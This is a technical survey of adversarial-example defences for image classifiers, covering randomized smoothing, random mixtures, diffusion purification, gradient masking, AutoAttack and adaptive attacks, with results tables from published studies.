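Let p_A be a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote and p_B an upper bound on the share of any other class. No perturbation with a Euclidean (ℓ2) length below R can change the winner, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.5 and at least 90% of the noisy copies are classified as "cat", so no other class has more than 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

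The proof relies on overlap. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, but the old and new clouds still overlap, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that the winning class's share is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, "cat" keeps at least 75% of the vote after a move of 0.3 and at least 50% after a move of 0.64, at which point another class could tie with it. This is the best possible bound without knowing more about the network, because a linear classifier can reach it.

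Nobody can compute the vote exactly, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which gave each certificate at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong and took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The procedure abstains if the vote is too close, and an attacker may be able to make it abstain often.

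Their ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of clean images, and provably right on 49% for every perturbation shorter than 0.5. Guaranteeing larger radii requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. At a radius of 3, the best classifier was provably right on 12% of images, and it was right on only 44% of clean images.

These radii are small compared with the changes allowed in attacks on SAP and ensemble adversarial training. In a 224 by 224 colour image, changing every pixel value by about a third of one level on the 0 to 255 scale produces a total change of length 0.5. The ImageNet transfer attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels.

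Within its radius, however, the guarantee covers every possible attack, including those not yet invented, and it holds for any network. Dhillon and colleagues' game-theoretic argument for SAP gave no such guarantee for any image. Smoothing adds noise with the same distribution to every image, so the effect of a small change to the image is easy to bound. But SAP's probabilities depend on the image, and Dhillon and colleagues did not bound the effect of changing them.

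The smoothed classifier is a fixed function of the image, and random draws only estimate its answer, so smoothing doesn't need to be unpredictable either. Gao and colleagues' objection to retraining therefore doesn't apply to the certificate. A network that has learned to tolerate noise classifies more of the noisy copies correctly, which makes the certified radius larger.

### Random mixtures of classifiers

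Defences that do rely on unpredictability also have theoretical support. Pinot and colleagues proved that a random classifier can outperform any fixed one. They took an arbitrary classifier, found the best attack on it, and added a second classifier that does as well as possible on the attacked images. Attacks that work on one then tend to fail on the other. Choosing between the two at random, with suitable probabilities, gives a lower worst-case risk than using the original classifier.

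The theorem assumes that the attacker faces a penalty for changing images, either for each image changed or for the size of the changes. Without a penalty, the attacker has no reason to leave any input alone. Pinot and colleagues gave an example in which such an attacker moves every input towards the threshold between the classes, and the defender's best response is to keep the original classifier. In the usual tests, attackers face no penalty as long as they stay within the budget.

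Meunier and colleagues proved that approximately optimal mixtures exist, but defenders still have to find them. Pinot and colleagues built a simple mixture by training one network on PGD examples, then training a second on adversarial examples made for the first. The defence used the first network 80% of the time and the second 20%. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, they reported 55% accuracy under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Their attack used these probabilities to compute the exact average over the two networks, so it had no sampling noise.

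The 55% is close to the accuracy expected if the attack had fooled only the PGD-trained network. If that network were right 42% of the time and its partner always right, the average would be 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 54%. An attack that also fooled the partner on every image would lower the average to about 34%, below the 42% that the PGD-trained network achieves alone. Such an attack was a real danger because the partner had no adversarial training against attacks on itself.

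Dbouk and Shanbhag developed ARC, an attack on random mixtures, and used it to break this mixture defence. They concluded that estimates of robustness based on existing adaptive attacks had been too optimistic. They still thought robust mixtures were worth pursuing, partly because running one network at a time saves computation, but they called for defences with proofs of robustness.

Even the exact average of a randomized classifier's scores can mislead an attacker. In the coin-flip example from the discussion of SAP, the two classifiers' average score is the same for every input, so its gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack leaves the input unchanged. But moving a "minus" input to either side would fool one of the two classifiers.

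### Purification with diffusion models

Many recent random defences try to clean the image before classifying it. Some use a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise, which adds noise to the image and then removes it in many small random steps. This is meant to remove the attacker's perturbation along with the noise. Another version uses an energy-based model, which gives realistic images a low score called the energy. The defence then moves the image towards lower energy in up to 1,500 noisy steps.

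Gao and colleagues expected diffusion-based purification to have the weakness they had found in other random defences, because adding noise makes the network's answers vary and removing the noise makes them steady again. They couldn't finish testing this because attacking a batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours, and attacking even one ImageNet image needed more memory than their graphics processor had.

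Memory is the main obstacle because an ordinary backward pass needs the results of every purification step, so many evaluations used approximate gradients. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoided the approximation by saving only the image and the random noise at each step. On the backward pass, they recompute one step at a time and pass its gradient to the step before. This gives the exact gradient for a given set of random draws. Memory use stays about the same however many steps there are, but the computation takes about twice as long.

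They compared this attack with BPDA, which replaces the gradient of the purification with a simpler one. The table gives their results on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. Both attacks averaged gradients over 20 random passes at each step.

| Purification model | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, continuous time | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Diffusion, discrete steps | 76.5% | 35.5% |
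| Energy-based | 49.8% | 6.1% |

BPDA had broken SAP, but here it missed most of the weaknesses. This fits Dhillon and Carlini's warning against using BPDA where an accurate gradient is available. Du and colleagues trained a version of the energy-based defence with smooth activations so that exact gradients would be useful. The original version had similar accuracy under BPDA.

The number of passes used for the final prediction also affected the results. In three trials on the same 60 images, Du and colleagues measured the continuous diffusion defence's accuracy at 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% with one pass, but between 55.0% and 58.3% with 50. They also warned that a defence can look weaker than it is if an attack is counted as successful as soon as any random pass gives a wrong answer.

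The diffusion defences kept some accuracy even with exact gradients, but the measured accuracy may still be too high. Du and colleagues used 100 attack steps with 20 gradients each, and Gao and colleagues had criticised an earlier test of diffusion purification for using only 100 steps with 20 to 30 gradients each.

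## How can gradient masking be told apart from robustness?

The diffusion defences kept some accuracy under exact gradients, either because they are partly robust or because the attacks were still too weak. To find out which, researchers check whether the results of different attacks contradict one another, and they design new attacks for the defence. These methods can expose masking but cannot prove that it is absent.

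### Three ways to obfuscate a gradient

Athalye and colleagues sorted obfuscated gradients into three kinds, according to what goes wrong when an attacker computes them.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so the gradient carries no information, as with rounding. The defence's designers wrote an attack for these codes and measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to replace the encoding's jumps with smooth ramps on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%. Numerical errors can also shatter a gradient, as they did in SAP.

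Stochastic gradients change from one pass to the next because the defence makes random choices. One ImageNet defence resizes each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and pads it at random to 331. Its designers attacked it with a small, fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the small set weakened the attack because the perturbation fitted only those patterns. Averaging over the full range of patterns cut accuracy to 0%.

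Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, only about 0.003% of it reaches the pixels, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move an image towards a more probable one before classification, has this weakness. Its designers thought it would be impractical to attack through the whole process and reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues skipped the long backward computation with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 9%.

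### The ICLR 2018 case study

These examples come from a study by Athalye and colleagues of nine papers that ICLR accepted in 2018. The researchers chose papers that reported white-box robustness without proving it mathematically, and attacked each defence under the conditions specified in its paper.

| Method | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
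| Input transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| SAP | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

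Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues counted six of these as completely broken and one as partly broken. The perturbation budget was 0.031 for most rows and 0.015 for cascade adversarial training, while the rows for input transformations and Defense-GAN use a different measure of distance. The third method detects adversarial examples by measuring how an image relates to its neighbours, and its authors told Athalye and colleagues they had not meant it as a defence. The SAP figure comes from the flawed test, but the corrected figure in the later erratum is almost the same.

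Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce, was the partial exception. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples by searching among the generator's own outputs, which avoided the long computation of the nearest image. A perfect version of the defence would leave those examples unchanged and misclassify them all, but the real version only approximates the nearest image, and its errors disrupted the attack. A second attack using BPDA succeeded 45% of the time, so much of the remaining 55% accuracy may come from the defence's imprecision.

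Adding PGD adversarial training to a masked defence did not always help. The accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from 80% in the original tests to 30% under the new attack, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone. The training had used the weak attack on the thermometer codes, so the network had learned to resist the wrong perturbations.

A defence without obfuscated gradients can still be weak. Cascade adversarial training, which trains a network partly on multi-step examples made for an earlier network, kept 15% accuracy against perturbations of size 0.015, compared with over 70% for PGD training. The paper that proposed it had already reported a similarly low figure under a strong attack, so Athalye and colleagues did not need to correct its result.

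"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" left out ensemble adversarial training because Tramèr and colleagues had claimed only black-box security for it. Its finding that seven of nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients therefore does not cover that method.

### The five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that should make a researcher suspect masking. Each contradicts an ordering of attack success rates that would hold if every attack found the worst perturbation allowed.

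1. **A single-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a point where the loss is high only compared with its immediate surroundings.
2. **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** Someone with the weights can always ignore them and run the black-box attack.
3. **An unlimited attack fails on some images.** An attacker who may change every pixel completely can replace the image with a picture of another class, so accuracy should be zero.
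4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.** Random changes mostly cancel out, which makes them a poor attack. If 100,000 random points within the budget include an adversarial example and the gradient attack found none, the gradient was a bad guide.
5. **A larger budget does not raise the success rate.** Every perturbation allowed at a budget of 4 is also allowed at 8.

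*Busting the Paper Ballot*, a study of voting classifiers, reports a clear case of the third sign. One network kept 16% accuracy under the momentum attack with a budget of 255 on the 0 to 255 scale, which lets the attack turn the input into any image. The researchers attributed this to gradient masking. They refined a different iterative attack rather than the momentum attack.

The table applies the signs to the measurements in the earlier sections. "Not reported" means neither the original papers nor the later attacks discussed above include a suitable test.

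| Sign | Single-step training | Ensemble adversarial training | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step beats iterative | No: 73.9% accuracy under Step-LL, 1.5% under its iterated form | No: error rate of 26–30% under Step-LL, 94–100% under a multi-step attack | Yes: 72.7% accuracy after one step, 80.2% after two, but with fewer prunings per step |
| Black-box beats white-box | Yes, if the white-box attack is Step-LL: error rate of 36.3% against 26.6% | Slightly with two fixed networks, no with three | Yes: 50.8% accuracy with the unpruned network's gradients, 76.7% with SAP's own |
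| Unlimited attack fails | Yes, for FGSM on MNIST: 43% accuracy | Not reported | Not reported |
| Random sampling succeeds | Not reported, but a random first step beat a gradient step on Inception v3 | Not reported, but a gradient step beat a random one | Not reported |
| Larger budget does not help | Yes, at small budgets under FGSM (label leaking) | Not reported for white-box attacks | No, but quadrupling the budget lowered accuracy by only 5.3 points |

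SAP's second entry doesn't quite fit the definition, because the unpruned network has the same weights as the target, but the same reasoning applies. The SAP paper's own results therefore showed two of the signs before anyone outside the team had attacked the method.

The first column shows that the signs of masking depend on both the network and the attack. Single-step training looks masked when Step-LL or FGSM is the white-box attack. The contradiction disappears under the iterated attack, because that attack fools nearly every image. The masking was real, but it stopped only attacks that rely on a single gradient. The missing white-box tests would change little for ensemble adversarial training, because a multi-step attack had already fooled almost every image.

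### Masking that the signs miss

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but others began to treat it as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues cited eight papers that had done so and re-examined one of the defences, parametric noise injection. This method adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. Its designers reported that it showed none of the five signs.

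Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked them using PGD with ten steps, five restarts and a perturbation budget of 4/255. For the results in the last column, each step averaged 25 gradients.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | Not needed |
| Noise in the weights | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
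| Noise in the activations | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% |

Noise in the weights appeared to raise robust accuracy by almost 10 points, but it lowered robust accuracy by more than 6 points when the attack used averaged gradients. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks the researchers trained, including six transformers, although the differences in the transformers were often under 2 points.

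The signs did not reveal this because noise can weaken several attacks without changing their order of strength. The network with noisy weights scored 71.2% under FGSM and 60.6% under PGD, so PGD, the iterative attack, was still stronger, as expected, but both scores were too high. Popovic and colleagues recommended adding averaged gradients to the checklist and warned that even this might not detect every case. They relied on the original paper for the claim that the defence passes the five checks.

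A yes-or-no checklist also can't show the degree of masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes several numerical measures of masking that take little compute and are meant to help detect it, as validation accuracy helps detect overfitting. The ratio of single-step to multi-step loss and the gradient alignment described earlier are measures of this type. The ensemble-trained networks would have ranked between ordinary and single-step-trained ones on these measures.

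### AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, the test suite behind the RobustBench leaderboard, in 2020. Its standard version has four parts:

- APGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at particular wrong classes.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
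- Square, a black-box attack that makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. It uses the network's scores and no gradients.

The second loss guards against the masking seen in defensive distillation. In its basic form, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss and its gradient do not vanish as cross-entropy can. Square guards against masking more generally, since useless gradients cannot mislead it.

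A second version of the suite, for random defences, keeps only the APGD attacks and averages 20 gradients at each step. Because it omits Square, it loses the protection against masked gradients.

### A defence that fooled the suite

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small image-denoising network, the front end, before an ordinary classifier with frozen weights. They adversarially trained only the front end, for one epoch or less and with a tiny learning rate. The front end barely changed the image, and all its operations were differentiable, yet the combined network's gradients became almost useless to an attacker.

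They also made random ensembles, which choose one of three networks for each pass. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, with ResNet-18 classifiers. The last attack ignores the front end on the backward pass.

| Defence | PGD | Square | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0% | 1% | Not needed |
| One network with a front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three networks | 2% | 76% | Not needed |
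| Random choice of three, each with a front end | 89% | 74% | 3% |

Of the two attacks, the front end stopped only PGD and random choice stopped only Square. Random choice probably worked against Square because Square compares scores from successive queries, which now came from different networks. Together the two changes stopped both attacks, even though the defended classifiers remained as fragile as before.

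The gap was largest when Boytsov and colleagues first gave the classifiers some adversarial training at a budget of 2/255. The random ensemble then scored 90.8% under AutoAttack's randomised version with Square added, while the best score on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time was 71.1%. Perturbations computed on the classifiers without their front ends cut the ensemble's score to 18.2%.

AutoAttack can work well against random ensembles. On ensembles of three different network designs without front ends, it left 29% to 47% accuracy, slightly below their members' average accuracy under PGD, while PGD on the whole ensemble left 64% to 67%. It failed when randomness and masking occurred together. Each attack in a fixed suite like AutoAttack covers a known weakness in the others, so a defence that disables the attacks in different ways can pass without being robust. This can happen unintentionally,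 because anyone who tries many defences and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score will tend to select defences that the suite tests badly.

The warning signs of gradient masking were more useful here. With a front end, accuracy fell slowly as the attacker's perturbation budget grew, and it stayed above zero even when the attacker could change every pixel by any amount.

*Ensemble everything everywhere*, a 2024 paper by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, had a similar problem, though not by design. Their defence feeds a network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and combines predictions from its intermediate layers. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. The attacks' perturbations also looked to people like the target class, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

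A team that included Carlini and Tramèr re-tested the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) and found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions severely masked the gradients. In the first version, from November 2024, they reported that adaptive attacks reduced accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. After fixing a bug, they revised the final accuracies to 11% and 14% in February 2025. The defence still lost most of its apparent robustness, but the correction shows, as the SAP erratum did, that attackers' code needs checking too.

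### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a specific, finished defence. Athalye and colleagues compared it to the final evaluation of a model on test data. If the defender changes the defence after seeing the result, a new attack has to be designed, because the old one no longer reflects full knowledge of the defence.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke thirteen published defences whose original evaluations had included adaptive attacks. They also observed that AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of several models whose accuracy under adaptive attack was close to zero. In one case, the gradient masking came from a redundant logarithm and softmax (the function that turns logits into probabilities).

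An adaptive attack can still be weak. Dbouk and Shanbhag broke the random mixtures, which had looked robust under an adaptive version of PGD in all five network designs they tested. Defenders who attack their own methods also have little reason to keep looking for a stronger attack after the first few fail.

The choice of threat model can also hide weaknesses. Athalye and colleagues thought that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the network's design and training method and query it. Tramèr and colleagues' threat model for ensemble adversarial training falls short of this standard because its non-interactive attacker cannot query the target. Their claim was clear enough for others to test, as Athalye and colleagues also asked, but it covered a weaker attacker than many real systems face.

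### Separating masking from robustness in a compression defence

Recent work on image compression shows how a comparison can separate masking from robustness. A compression defence encodes and decodes the image before classification to try to remove the perturbation. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested several neural compression models in front of an ImageNet classifier. One, Hyperprior, is designed to keep the decoded image close to the original. Another, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting that makes it fill in plausible detail lost in compression.

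The table gives accuracy at a budget of 4/255 after ten attack steps.

| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 61.7% |
| Computed without knowledge of the defence | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Exact gradient through the defence | 78.8% | 35.9% |
| BPDA, treating compression as no change | 10.9% | 56.4% |
| BPDA, using a trained substitute network | 1.0% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior seemed robust to attacks that used its exact gradient, but it lost nearly all its accuracy when the attacker used a different gradient. Räber and colleagues confirmed that this was because the exact gradient helped the attacker no more than random noise did. After 400 attack steps at 8/255, accuracy was 79.2% with the exact gradient and 78.7% with noise.

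Of these attacks, the one using the exact gradient worked best against CRDR, as expected if the gradient is informative. Taking more steps still lowered accuracy at 4/255 considerably, from 36.1% after ten steps to 19.9% after 200 and 19.2% after 400, on a smaller set of images. The small change between 200 and 400 steps suggests that this attack was close to its limit. After 400 steps, accuracy was 6.5% at 8/255 and 1.3% at 16/255, so CRDR did not show the third sign.

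Räber and colleagues concluded that realism itself, not masking, makes these defences harder to attack, but their evidence suggests only that realism does not add masking. With realism turned down, CRDR kept 7.7% accuracy at 4/255, from a clean accuracy of only 46.1%, and its loss surface was about as irregular as with realism turned up. Both surfaces were roughly six times as irregular as the undefended classifier's, so both versions may involve some masking. Adding CRDR to 11 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench lowered their accuracy in every case, so any robustness it provides did not add to theirs.

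### A random defence from 2026

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators and start from random states. They reported more kinds of evidence than the SAP paper did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.8% on clean images. At 8/255, it was 76.6% under AutoAttack's randomised version, 76.1% under 100 steps of PGD with averaged gradients, and 81.8% under Square.

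They took the Square result as a good sign because that attack left more accuracy than the white-box attacks did. This is weak evidence when the network is random. In Boytsov and colleagues' table, Square left 76% accuracy on a random ensemble that PGD reduced to 2%, so Square can fail against a classifier with almost no robustness.

A transfer attack using perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 cut accuracy to 70.6%, 6 points lower than under AutoAttack, which had full access to the network. This is the second warning sign of gradient masking. Habibi and colleagues acknowledged that AutoAttack had not found the worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks might lower accuracy further. Until someone designs such an attack for the oscillators, 70.6% is a better upper bound on the network's robustness than the 76.6% in the paper's abstract.

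### When a higher cost to the attacker counts

A defence that fails these tests may still make attacks take more computation. Athalye and colleagues gave no credit for this. They were right when judging claims of white-box robustness, which means that adversarial examples are rare, not that they are slow to find. But the extra computation may matter to someone defending a running system.

Masking can protect against attackers who know little about the defence, but only until they learn how it works. Hyperprior kept 48.8% accuracy against perturbations made without knowledge of the defence, but its robustness to an informed attacker was close to zero. Athalye and colleagues noted that one of the input transformations they broke, which rebuilds the image from patches of clean pictures, might be more effective against an attacker who did not know exactly how it worked.

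Randomness can also hinder an attacker who is limited to queries. Choosing randomly among three ordinary networks raised accuracy under the Square attack from 1% to 76%. The attacker could average out the randomness by repeating each query, but would have to pay for the extra queries and risk detection on every image. The benefit disappears if the attacker can train a surrogate model and transfer perturbations from it, because this needs no queries at the time of the attack.

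Extra effort for the attacker matters less if it is needed only once. The substitute network that broke Hyperprior took some effort to train, but the attacker could then use it for every image. Making each pass through the network slower doesn't help the defender much either, because it slows ordinary use as well as attacks. Räber and colleagues reported that one diffusion defence needed over an hour to process 100 images, compared with half a second for the classifier alone.

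A defender who relies on the effort an attack takes should state that effort, for example as the number of queries needed for each successful adversarial image, and test the claim with adaptive attacks designed to minimise it. The result is an upper bound on the effort required, just as measured accuracy is an upper bound on robustness. For SAP, the estimate of 23 days to attack 512 images assumed the original team's code and hardware, and a faster implementation would have lowered the estimate without any change to the defence.
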